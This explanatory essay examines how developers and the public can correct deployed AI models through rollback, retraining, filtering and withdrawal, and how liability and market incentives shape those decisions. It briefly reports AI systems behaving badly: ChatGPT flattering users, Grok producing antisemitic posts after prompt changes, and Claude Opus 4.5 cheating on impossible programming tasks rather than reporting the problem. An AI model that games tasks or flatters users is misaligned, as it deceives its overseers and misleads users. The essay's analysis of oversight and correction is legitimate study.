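# Who Can Correct a Deployed AI Model: Developers' Control of Retraining, Rollback and Withdrawal, and the Public's Means of Correction

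## What it means to correct an AI model or an institution

Correcting an AI model means changing what the model does, or ending its use, after people have begun to rely on it. The company that built the model can often do this within days. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its chatbot, ChatGPT, flatter users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on a Friday, recognized the fault on the Sunday, and began returning to an earlier version on the Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

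Institutions usually take far longer to correct than AI models. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence government policy and public attitudes, which *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) cites as a case of companies turning economic power against the public interest. Elections, courts and product recalls exist to correct institutions, but the industry was trying to sway the governments and voters who could have used them.

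OpenAI itself decided to reverse its product, so the few days this took show how fast a willing company can act. The comparison seems to favour AI, but it is a poor guide to what happens when the company is unwilling or does not agree that anything is wrong.

A model of the kind behind ChatGPT consists of weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Training sets these weights. OpenAI starts from a base model that has been through a first round of training and trains it further on examples of good answers. It then has the model answer prompts, rates the answers, and adjusts the weights so that highly rated answers become more likely. Deployment means putting the trained model into use, either in the developer's own product or through a connection that lets other companies' software send it requests. A version is one state of the model, and a developer may release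 several in a year under the same name.

A correction lever is any action that changes or ends a deployed model's behaviour, such as retraining it, adding a filter, returning users to an earlier version (a rollback) or ending all access (a withdrawal). In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) list levers ranging from blocking a single user to destroying the model, and note that most work only while the developer controls access.

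### Four steps and a delay

Correcting an AI model or an institution takes four steps: someone notices the fault, someone decides to act on it, someone carries out the change, and the change then has to last. O'Brien and colleagues describe a similar process for AI companies, borrowed from computer security: preparation, monitoring, execution and follow-up. They include the decision to act in execution, which is reasonable for a company handling its own emergency. Treating the decision as a separate step is more helpful when the people who notice a fault, those who decide about it and those who can change the model have different interests.

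The delay before a correction takes effect is then a sum:

total delay = notice time + decision time + execution time

Durability has no term in the sum, but a change that does not last starts the clock again.

In an invented example, a lender wrongly turns down qualified applicants from one district, either because hundreds of loan officers follow a faulty rule in a handbook or because a model has learned that rule. Either way, complaints take 90 days to reveal the pattern. Rewriting the handbook and retraining the staff takes 150 days, while reverting the model takes two. The table gives the delay in days, first when managers decide in 60 days and then when they profit from the rule and hold out for 600.

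| | Notice | Decision | Execution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handbook, willing managers | 90 | 60 | 150 | 300 |
| Model, willing managers | 90 | 60 | 2 | 152 |
| Handbook, reluctant managers | 90 | 600 | 150 | 840 |
| Model, reluctant managers | 90 | 600 | 2 | 692 |

The model saves 148 days in both cases, which is about half of the delay when managers are willing and less than a fifth when they are reluctant. The saving makes no difference if the managers never decide.

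AI can shorten the other terms too, though less reliably. A developer can see in one place how people use its model, and OpenAI needed only a weekend of user feedback and internal signals to recognise the flattery. Other harms build up slowly, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, and may not show in any single conversation. The refused applicant knows that the lender turned her down, but not that it also turned down her neighbours. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes pooling individual reports, arguing that research into "democratic" AI has focused on giving the public a say while a model is being built and has mostly neglected how people can raise problems afterwards.

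Developers may well take longer to decide on a correction as a model ages. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model prone to inventing facts, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues observe that neither had been available long enough for much other software to depend on it, and worry that companies will hesitate more once other products depend on their models. This is a version of Collingridge's dilemma, which *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is clear, change has become expensive. If a model runs on the developer's own computers, the engineering may stay cheap, but changing the model becomes more disruptive for everyone who depends on it, which gives the developer a reason to delay.

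Quick execution also has a drawback. A developer that can add a filter in an afternoon can remove it just as quickly, whereas slow institutions are also slow to undo their reforms. Outsiders may not hear that the filter was added or removed. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not announce the April update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle.

### The argument that AI is easy to correct

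The best-known case for optimism is "AI is easy to control", a 2023 essay by the researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose. It addresses the risk of human extinction, which they put at about 1%, but much of its reasoning also applies to ordinary faults. The AI safety researcher Byrnes (2023) quotes the essay at length and disputes it in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*.

Pope and Belrose start by comparing AI models with people. Parents and teachers shape a child from outside, through example, reward and punishment, and often get the opposite of what they intended. The developer of an AI model can read every weight and control everything the model receives as input. It can also apply gradient descent, a procedure that calculates which small change to each weight would make a desired answer more likely, and then makes those changes. And it can reset the model and repeat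 an experiment exactly, so the model never adapts to being studied. A government cannot inspect, change or reset a ministry in any of these ways.

Byrnes accepts that developers can view and adjust a model's weights, but thinks this is a long way from understanding them. If a model reliably answers "apple" when one expected "banana", he writes, finding a satisfying explanation might take decades, whereas the designers of an aeroplane that pitched oddly could usually find the cause quickly. Pope replies in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* that the argument never depended on understanding, because adjusting the weights directly controls a system better than trying to influence it from outside, even when the person adjusting them has no idea how the system works internally.

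Pope seems to be right about the speed of correction, but a correction can be imprecise. A developer that cannot explain a behaviour can still train it away, but has to rely on tests to find out what else has changed, and the tests can miss some of those changes. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, may have combined to produce the flattery.

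Another objection concerns AI that keeps learning after deployment. Tests describe such a system only as it was when tested, and Byrnes expects the most powerful future systems to be of this type. Belrose replied under Byrnes's post that developers can include continued learning in their tests, and can also interrupt a system's reasoning or return it to an earlier state. Another commenter, Sam Marks, agreed about many of the advantages but feared that systems much more capable than people would learn to produce work that merely looks good to its graders.

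The disagreement has continued with newer models. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* contends that models have become better at following their developers' intentions as they have become more capable. Commenters objected, and one cited documentation for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 showing that the model cheated on impossible programming tasks 35% of the time, even when told to report the problem instead. So a developer's control is real but imperfect. The post also acknowledges that the developer's intention includes the user's "most of the time, but not always".

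That qualification points to a premise missing from the optimistic argument, that whoever holds the weights wants to correct the model's faults. Even if the holder can change the model's behaviour quickly and cheaply, faults will be corrected only if the holder wants to correct them. This is fairly safe to assume for the danger Pope and Belrose had in mind, since developers have every reason to correct a model that is plotting to kill them. It is much less safe to assume for a model that keeps users talking longer than is good for them, or for the lender's profitable rule. Byrnes makes the same point about takeover by AI: "there could be an easy technical solution, but people don't use it".

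Researchers call an AI system corrigible if it does not resist correction or shutdown by the people authorised to order it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which presents a method for giving AI systems corrigible goals, warns that corrigibility would also allow someone to turn a system from broadly beneficial goals to "limited private interests", and that it therefore matters who may make updates and which updates they may make. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) treats deciding whose interests come first when developer, customer and user disagree as partly a governance choice that engineering cannot settle.

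### Technical and social correctability

"Easy to correct" can refer to two different properties. **Technical correctability** is how quickly, cheaply and precisely whoever controls a model can change or stop it. **Social correctability** is how reliably the people affected by a model can get it changed or stopped, whoever controls it. The invented lender's model has very high technical correctability, because the lender can correct it in two days. Its social correctability may be close to zero for applicants in the affected district. Cutting the two days to two minutes would not help them, because the time needed to make the change was never their obstacle. An ombudsman with access to the lending records and the power to order a change might help them a great deal, even with no better engineering.

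*Who Can Change Course?* (2026) describes a closely related idea, "authoritative corrigibility", which is an institution's capacity to link a well-supported challenge with a decision that can change practice. This requires a way to put evidence on record, access to someone with responsibility, a reasoned answer that is open to review, and the practical power to carry out that answer. An advisory panel fails if its findings never reach the people who control the contracts or the deployment. An authority that keeps a system running after a complaint can pass if it documents its reasons and can still revise the decision. This seems the right standard for social correctability too. Affected people are sometimes mistaken about the fault or the remedy, and they also disagree with one another, so they need a dependable way to get a decision from someone able to act on it rather than a right to have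 every demand met.

### Direct and indirect routes

People outside the developer can get a model corrected directly or indirectly. In the direct route, an authority orders the holder to change or stop the model. In the indirect route, customers, journalists, investors or employees put pressure on the company that owns the model and hope that it will act. In the delay formula, a direct order replaces the company's decision time with the authority's, while indirect pressure leaves the decision with the company but gives it more reason to act quickly.

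The direct route can be very fast. In 2026 the US government gave the developer Anthropic 90 minutes to take down two of its models, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, after Amazon had told officials of a way around one model's safeguards. But the warning came from a large company with access to the Treasury secretary, and Axios found no settled answer to who should make such a decision or on what evidence. The episode is therefore stronger evidence that a government can order a model taken down than that the people affected by a model can get it corrected.

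*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) offers a scale for judging means of correction. The top grade requires an outside body that has legal authority to correct, modify or halt a system and has used that authority. Arrangements that work mainly through voluntary compliance, a company's internal procedures or indirect channels rate as "strained", one step above having no external mechanism. This ranking is fair as a judgement of reliability, but indirect pressure may still be quicker in a particular case, especially where no legal order is available.

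### When institutions stop answering to people

Both routes assume that companies and governments have some reason to listen. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could erode that reason, a process they call gradual disempowerment. People keep economies and states roughly in line with what they want partly explicitly, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly implicitly, because institutions need their work and thinking. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a motive to educate them, and one that relies on human soldiers and police has to consider that they might refuse an order.

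If AI takes over most of that work, the implicit pressure weakens and the explicit means become much less effective. A strike achieves little against an employer that can run on AI labour. Elections might continue while governments depended less and less on voters. Kulveit and colleagues cite as a precedent states that live mainly on oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their citizens because they need their taxes less. They also expect the losses to compound. Companies enriched by AI could use their wealth to shape policy and opinion, and a state that redistributed that wealth would gain economic leverage over citizens who had come to depend on it.

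The public could lose influence over the owners of AI systems even if every system did exactly what its owner asked and accepted every correction its owner made. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. They add that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing this outcome.

The thesis is a forecast, supported largely by historical analogy. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's page for *Gradual Disempowerment* agreed that society's regard for human interests probably rests on human labour, but thought power was more likely to end up with some people, or with misaligned AI systems, than to be lost by humanity as a whole. If it ends up with some people, the means of correction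 could still work for the few who control them.

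## How a developer changes, restricts, reverts or withdraws a model

A developer can correct a model in several ways, and the less drastic ones leave the model itself unchanged. Much of the vocabulary comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who sort "deployment corrections" into five groups: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use the model, limits on its features, bans on particular uses, and shutdown. Their list omits editing a model's instructions and returning to an earlier version, though developers have since done both publicly. The table adds these two and orders all the measures from least to most drastic. The times are rough estimates and start from the decision to act.

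| Lever | What changes | Time needed | What stays unfixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the system prompt | Instructions sent with every request | Minutes to hours | Tendencies in the weights |
| Adding or retraining a classifier | A filter on requests and answers | Hours to weeks | Whatever the filter fails to recognise |
| Rerouting | Which model answers | Hours | The first model, and any fault both share |
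| Limiting users or features | Who can use the model, how much and for what | Minutes to days | The behaviour, for everyone who still has access |
| Rollback | Which version users reach | About a day | Faults of the earlier version |
| Retraining | The weights | Days to months | Cases the training examples miss |
| Withdrawal | Everyone's access | Minutes to hours | The weights, which the developer can deploy again |
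| Deleting weights | The developer's own copy | Hours | Copies that others hold |

The heavier levers are not always slower. Withdrawing a model takes less engineering than retraining it, but costs far more in lost business.

### Editing the instructions

A system prompt is text that the developer places ahead of every conversation to tell the model how to behave. Editing it takes little work, but the model follows the new text only as far as its training allows. The New York Times tested the effect of such edits on Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, by asking it political questions as xAI changed its instructions. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, xAI's updates had moved Grok to the right on more than half of the questions by 11 July 2025, especially those about government and the economy,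 but it still leaned left on abortion and discrimination.

A prompt is also easy to tamper with. At about 3:15 AM on 14 May 2025, someone changed Grok's prompt without authorisation, according to an xAI statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). For a few hours, Grok raised the subject of ‘white genocide’ in unrelated conversations, including one about a baseball player's statistics. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI then restored the previous prompt. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised edit for an incident that February. Requiring a second person to approve every edit would make tampering harder but would also slow corrections.

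### The Grok incident of July 2025

Two months later, faulty instructions caused a more serious failure. xAI published a detailed account, which *Groks instructies* reproduces. At about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July, the company updated code that sits between X and the language model. The update unintentionally added discontinued instructions to Grok's input. These included instructions to be unafraid of offending "people who are politically correct" and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok then produced antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior' and blames 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

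xAI staff noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and disabled Grok on X at about 3:13 PM. The update had been live for 16 hours by then, including at least three after staff noticed the fault. Other services that used xAI's models kept running.

Engineers ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see which part matters. They traced the behaviour to three lines: the one about causing offence, the one about matching tone, and one that told Grok to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. Together these led Grok to echo any hatred already in a thread. xAI deleted all the added instructions, replayed the posts that had triggered the behaviour, and added more monitoring and more checks before release. It published its explanation late on Friday 11 July.

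The fix appears to have worked, but xAI's diagnosis is open to question. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI had also told Grok in its public instructions not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). xAI's account does not mention that edit. Yet the company removed the permission from Grok 3 after the posts, while the prompt for the newer Grok 4 allowed such statements if they were well supported, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts* records that the historian Angus Johnston disputed the idea that users had simply manipulated Grok into the posts. Engadget found that some of the Nazi references came without prompting. Outsiders could read the published prompt but could not repeat xAI's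 experiments, so they had to rely on the company's account of which change caused the posts.

The incident also left material online that xAI could not remove by editing the prompt. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. xAI edited the prompt again in mid-July, adding a line that told the model to rely on its own independent analysis (Willison, 2025).

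### Filters, rerouting and limits

Anthropic added a classifier to its Fable 5 model in 2026. The classifier is a second model that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Plans the company published in October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) still displays, describe a classifier that updates its score while the model is writing, so that users do not wait for a check at the end. When someone finds a way around the classifier, staff retrain it on the new pattern and test it again. If they cannot do that immediately, they strengthen the model's prompt in the meantime.

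Filters also block harmless requests. If 100 of a million daily requests are dangerous, a classifier that catches 95 of them and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest will turn away about 5,000 harmless requests a day. A looser setting would block fewer harmless requests but let more dangerous ones through. Filtering also uses computing power. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring of its models adds about 20% in computing overhead, though this monitoring covers much more than filtering customers' requests.

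Rerouting sends some requests to a different model. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, listed this as a possible interim measure. Anthropic could switch to a less capable model in one subject area and leave the rest of the service alone. Anthropic promised to choose, among measures that were safe enough, the one that changed least for customers, which may also mean that few customers notice a correction.

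A developer can also restrict users and features by blocking an account, capping the number of requests per hour, or stopping the model from browsing the web. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company raises its hourly cap and people start running the model as an unattended agent, some of them to destabilise a small country. The company restores the lower cap under its emergency procedure, exempting pre-approved customers such as emergency services. It takes several months to find the culprits and add more targeted restrictions, and until then the cap applies to all other customers.

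### Returning to an earlier version

A rollback is quick because the developer has already trained, tested and run the older version. The developer also doesn't have to diagnose the problem first. In April 2025, OpenAI could remove the flattery from ChatGPT before knowing which part of the update had caused it.

But a rollback discards the whole update. OpenAI lost several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. Reverting also brings back any fault the update had fixed, including security holes. Customers who have rewritten their software for the new version have to change it again, while those who chose to stay on a particular version, known as a pinned version, may never have received either the fault or the fix.

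The older version may not be safe either, even if it seemed harmless a year ago, because people keep finding new ways to get more out of existing models, for example by connecting them to other software. O'Brien and colleagues therefore advise withdrawing previous versions as well when it is unclear whether reverting would solve the problem.

### Why retraining is imprecise

Of the developer's options, retraining comes closest to repairing the model itself. Training an existing model further may take days or weeks, while building a new base model takes months.

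Changing one behaviour is difficult because the same weights contribute to many different answers, so an adjustment that makes one answer more likely will shift others too. Developers also train models on examples, and a model may generalise from them wrongly. After training on refusals to explain how to poison someone, it might refuse only requests with similar wording and still answer the same request phrased differently. Or it might start refusing to tell a pet owner whether rat poison is dangerous to dogs.

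Retraining may also hide an ability without removing it. O'Brien and colleagues list training on human ratings among the ways to remove a dangerous capability, but concede in a footnote that it only steers the model away from dangerous answers. Anthropic evidently shared this view in 2025. In its policy, it told staff to test models without safety training, because that training could obscure the models' abilities. Staff were also to train the models to refuse as little as possible. Anthropic also warned that further training would probably make safeguards easy to bypass or remove. Anyone who can train the corrected model further may therefore be able to restore the old behaviour.

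Repeated training can also change how capable a model is. The same policy required a full new safety assessment once six months' worth of further training and similar improvements had accumulated. Such testing takes time, which a prompt edit or a rollback would save.

### Withdrawal and deletion

Withdrawing a model stops all its faults at once because nobody can use it. O'Brien and colleagues describe a case in which less drastic measures would fail. Attackers use one company's leaked model to find ways past another company's filters faster than the second company can fix them. The second company considers keeping the service open to approved customers, but realises that the attackers could break into those customers' accounts, and withdraws the model completely. Withdrawal seriously harms customers whose own products stop working, and in some industries an interruption could kill people.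 Customers can reduce the harm if they have a less capable model or human operators ready to take over.

OpenAI has been working on faster ways to stop models in its own laboratories. Its *Safety* page lists Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads, announced on 9 November 2026. Nine days later, *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that staff can halt a model's output in research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction. Experiments are easier to stop than released products because no customer depends on them.

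Deleting the weights is the only step a developer cannot undo. In 2025, Anthropic planned to delete them only if it could not protect them from theft. If it could not prevent misuse of a model, it would withdraw the model and offer a weaker one. Deletion does not remove copies already stolen or shared, and a developer that keeps its training data and methods can build a similar model again. Access to weights is harder to obtain than access to a prompt. Anthropic planned to require several people to authorise access and to make it temporary, so that no employee would have permanent control.

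### Preparing before a fault appears

Much of the framework by O'Brien and colleagues covers what a developer must do before correcting a model. During preparation, the developer decides which warning signs should trigger which correction, names the people who may order it, and writes into customers' contracts that it may restrict or withdraw the model. The developer then monitors the model using its own usage records and outside sources, including journalists. During execution, staff make the correction, alert customers and regulators, and move essential services to their fallbacks. In the follow-up, they repair the model, restore service and review what went wrong.

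Under the framework, a single team would run all this, modelled on the security centres that many companies staff around the clock. Some corrections should start automatically, because a failure may spread faster than people can respond. Others need a human decision, because preset thresholds won't catch every failure.

Most of these measures work only if the developer controls access to the model, so the framework's first recommendation is that developers keep that control and take care when a partner also holds the weights. In a later summary, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that governments could require developers to keep this control and maintain incident response plans.

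### What developers promise in writing

Anthropic has weakened its promises about withdrawing models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's policy, in 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic promised to withdraw a model and replace it with a less capable one if neither the required safeguards nor interim measures were adequate. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the promise to withdraw no longer appears in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

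The new policy commits Anthropic to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that can automate or greatly accelerate AI research. If Anthropic has a clear lead over all competitors, it must delay for as long as it lacks a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It must also delay if every relevant competitor has strong safety measures and its own are weaker. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider" a pause. It argues that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful will set the pace. This argument is somewhat persuasive for deployed models too, since users of a withdrawn model can switch to a competitor's. But the policy gives outsiders no stated condition under which Anthropic must withdraw a model already in use.

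The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model with "High" dangerous capabilities until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends the safeguards needed to do this. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, which covers incident response and explains how the company's practices fit new laws in California and the European Union.

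Both companies have since held models back voluntarily. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks, which was one reason the company tightened its safeguards. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models, Eadicicco reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). These decisions show that a developer will sometimes accept a delay for the sake of safety, but they are weaker evidence that it would withdraw a model customers already rely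 on.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's policy on catastrophic risks, make the final decision on deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve any deployment justified mainly by the risks that rivals' models already pose. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. Because the policy covers only catastrophic risks, a model that flatters its users or rejects qualified borrowers would not trigger it.

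## When a developer gains by leaving a fault in place

Developers' written policies mostly concern catastrophic risks, so whether a developer corrects an ordinary fault depends largely on what the fault earns it and what it costs. A simple model separates the quantities. Let B be the weekly profit from leaving the faulty version in place, H the weekly harm to everyone, C the one-off cost of correcting the fault, and T the number of weeks it would otherwise last. The remaining quantity, a, is the share of the harm that returns to the firm through liability or lost customers. A firm that considers only its own money corrects the fault when

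aHT > BT + C

On the same narrow accounting, society gains from the correction when

HT > BT + C

The two conditions differ only in a. If a is below one, some corrections would benefit society but lose the firm money.

In an invented example, B = $5m, H = $20m, C = $10m and T = 10. Correcting the fault avoids $200m of harm and costs $60m, of which $50m is lost profit, so it is worthwhile overall. But the firm corrects it only if a, the share of the harm that returns to the firm, exceeds 60/200, or 0.30. If a is 0.20, the firm would give up $60m to save $40m, so it leaves the fault in place. The table changes one number at a time.

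| Case | Harm avoided | Cost of correcting | Firm acts if a exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | $200m | $60m | 0.30 |
| Correction costs nothing (C = 0) | $200m | $50m | 0.25 |
| Fault earns twice as much (B = $10m) | $200m | $110m | 0.55 |
| New version due in two weeks (T = 2) | $40m | $20m | 0.50 |

Better engineering lowers C, but even if C were zero, the threshold would only fall from 0.30 to 0.25, because most of the cost of a correction is the profit the firm gives up. The last row suggests that a developer that frequently replaces its models has more reason to leave a fault until the next version.

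### How liability returns harm to the firm

Accident law tries to raise a by making those who cause harm pay for it. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared this approach with direct regulation on four points: whether the firm or the authority knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for all the harm, whether it might never face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Better knowledge on the firm's side favours liability, because the firm can weigh the costs and harms itself. The possibilities that it cannot pay or will escape a lawsuit favour regulation, because both lower a. Shavell concluded, in the words of the 1983 working-paper version, that liability suits the typical accident, while activities that seriously endanger health or the environment need direct constraints. In Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability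 and Regulation*, using both together generally works best.

Regulation and liability often both work poorly for AI faults. The developer knows far more than any regulator about how its model behaves, and many victims, like the refused loan applicants, may never learn enough to sue. Suppose that one victim in four sues and half of those win full compensation. The firm then pays for 12.5% of the harm, or $25m in the invented example, and would fix the fault only if it expected to lose more than $35m in custom.

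Victims who do sue may struggle to prove their case. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) attributes this to the opacity of AI systems and the number of companies involved in building and deploying them. The European Union has recognised the difficulty in its revised Product Liability Directive, but it never adopted a separate proposed directive on AI liability. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) points out that suing the provider of an AI legal service takes the same expertise and money that its users lacked when they turned to AI.

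Juries may also shift blame away from the company. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, had 199 Americans read descriptions of accidents involving generative AI and divide the fault among the victim, the user, the company deploying the system and the AI itself. About 36% assigned fault to the AI. When participants then learned that an AI cannot bear legal fault and divided it again, some of the AI's share went to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of these cases, depending on how one calculates the shift. This matters most under contributory negligence, a rule that denies victims any compensation if they were even slightly at fault. The range is wide, though, and participants answered a survey rather than deliberating after a trial.

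Even when a claim succeeds, the developer may bear only part of the liability. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2026 Colorado law that divides fault between developers and deployers in certain discrimination cases, according to how much each contributed. If a court assigned 40% of the fault to the developer and 60% to the lender, the developer's incentive to correct the model would depend on its 40% share, unless the lender could recover more from it by contract.

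### When the firm cannot pay

A firm is "judgment proof" if it could not pay everything a court might order it to pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that such a firm treats any liability above its assets as equal to its assets. Someone with $30,000 regards a possible $100,000 judgment as a possible $30,000 loss.

In the simplest version of his model, x is the cost of precautions, p(x) the probability of an accident given that spending, L the resulting loss and y the firm's assets. The socially best choice of x minimises x + p(x)L, but a firm with assets below L minimises x + p(x)y. Suppose a precaution costs $1,000 and cuts the probability of the $100,000 accident by two percentage points. It reduces expected harm by $2,000 but saves the person with $30,000 only $600 on average, so that person doesn't take it.

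The same thing can happen in the example of the faulty model. Suppose courts would hold the developer liable for half of the $200m harm, so that a would be 0.50, above the threshold of 0.30. But by the time of the judgment, the developer has spent the profits or paid them out to its owners, and has only $40m left. The effective value of a is therefore 0.20, which is below the threshold, so the developer leaves the fault in place.

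Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish firms that cannot pay full damages from firms that escape lawsuits, two problems that earlier writers had often treated as one. If only one victim in four wins compensation, a court could restore the firm's incentive to prevent harm by quadrupling the damages, but higher damages cannot take more from a firm that has already lost everything it owns.

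How far the problem affects AI developers depends on their size. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which of them could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, many start-ups could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to ask investors for more money. Trout put Anthropic's value at about $60 billion, but Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that it could go public at more than $1 trillion. A $20 billion judgment would now be less likely to ruin the largest start-ups, though a bigger disaster still might ruin them.

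Smaller companies can run out of money much sooner. Character.AI, a chatbot company, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 after several families sued it, claiming that their children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using its service. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50m and says the company also blamed high development costs, so the lawsuits were probably one cause among several. The threat of liability evidently affected the company, but it planned to keep operating while it looked for a buyer, and by then its owners had little left to lose from further claims.

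Compulsory insurance is one remedy. An insured firm pays for expected harm in advance through its premiums, even if it could never pay for the accident itself. A firm in that position rarely buys full cover voluntarily. Shavell points out that if the person with $30,000 insured against the whole $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on others. Insurance also encourages care only if the insurer can observe the firm's precautions and adjust its terms to match. Otherwise the firm may take less care than it did uninsured, because someone else pays. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) adds that such requirements may undesirably keep some firms with few assets out of an activity.

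Insurers are withdrawing cover for AI. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies, and *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes government measures to build up the market. The loss of cover could strengthen or weaken developers' incentive to correct faults. A rich developer without insurance has to pay claims itself, so it has more reason to correct them. If the developer is poor, more of its victims go uncompensated.

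### When customers and investors are faster than the law

Market pressure can make a developer take more care without any lawsuit. Trout concludes from a review of economic research that this pressure achieves much of what liability would when the people harmed are the firm's own customers. A chatbot that invents facts is less useful for important work, so a developer that solves the problem gains an advantage over its competitors.

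Business customers should be especially effective. They can often measure what a fault costs them, they know whom to call, and they can move a large contract elsewhere. Axios credits Anthropic's lead over its rivals largely to its early focus on such customers, so the company has a strong reason to keep them satisfied. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also promised to cover certain losses of other parties without an upper limit. Investors have similar concerns. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* expects failures by AI agents to hurt shareholders through legal liability and tighter regulation.

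Fear of losing users can push a developer to correct a fault faster than any regulator could. OpenAI began to withdraw an update that made its model flatter users before a regulator could plausibly have opened an investigation, although it is unclear how much this fear contributed to its speed.

However, customers can punish only the faults they notice. Trout finds that firms take less care when buyers cannot judge a product's safety, and that more competition can weaken the effect of reputation. People harmed by someone else's use of a model have even less influence. An applicant refused a loan has no contract with the developer to cancel, and the lender that has one may be content with the model. The market is also a weak check on rare disasters, because preventing them gives a developer no reliable competitive advantage.

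Competition can also raise B. If rivals keep a profitable fault, a developer that removes its own may lose market share as well as the immediate revenue, and a start-up that stops growing may lose its investors. Trout considers this pressure at least as serious a problem as limited assets, and doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. That doubt is only an intuition, whereas studies of environmental damage, which Trout also cites, found strong evidence that limited assets make firms less careful. Trout recommends compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks and works for a company that insures AI, so there is reason for some caution about the policy advice.

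### What the model leaves out

The model counts the firm's profit from the faulty version but not the value users get from it. Suppose users would lose $16m a week if the developer corrected the fault. Counting that loss, correction would cost society $220m to avoid $200m of harm, so leaving the fault alone would be slightly better. A developer with a = 0.5 would correct it anyway, because correction would cost it $60m and save it $100m. Bad publicity could raise a above one, if a minor but embarrassing fault cost the developer more than it cost everyone else. Developers can therefore correct too much as well as too little, for example by adding filters that block many harmless requests. Measures of engagement, such as OpenAI's, do not establish whether users benefit from a faulty version, because people may keep returning to a product that is bad for them.

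Delay also weakens the incentive to correct a fault, because the developer profits from it every week but may not have to pay a court judgment for years. At a discount rate of 15% a year, a $100m judgment four years away is worth about $57m today. That is less than the $60m cost of correcting the fault, so a developer that expects to pay for half the harm would still leave it in place.

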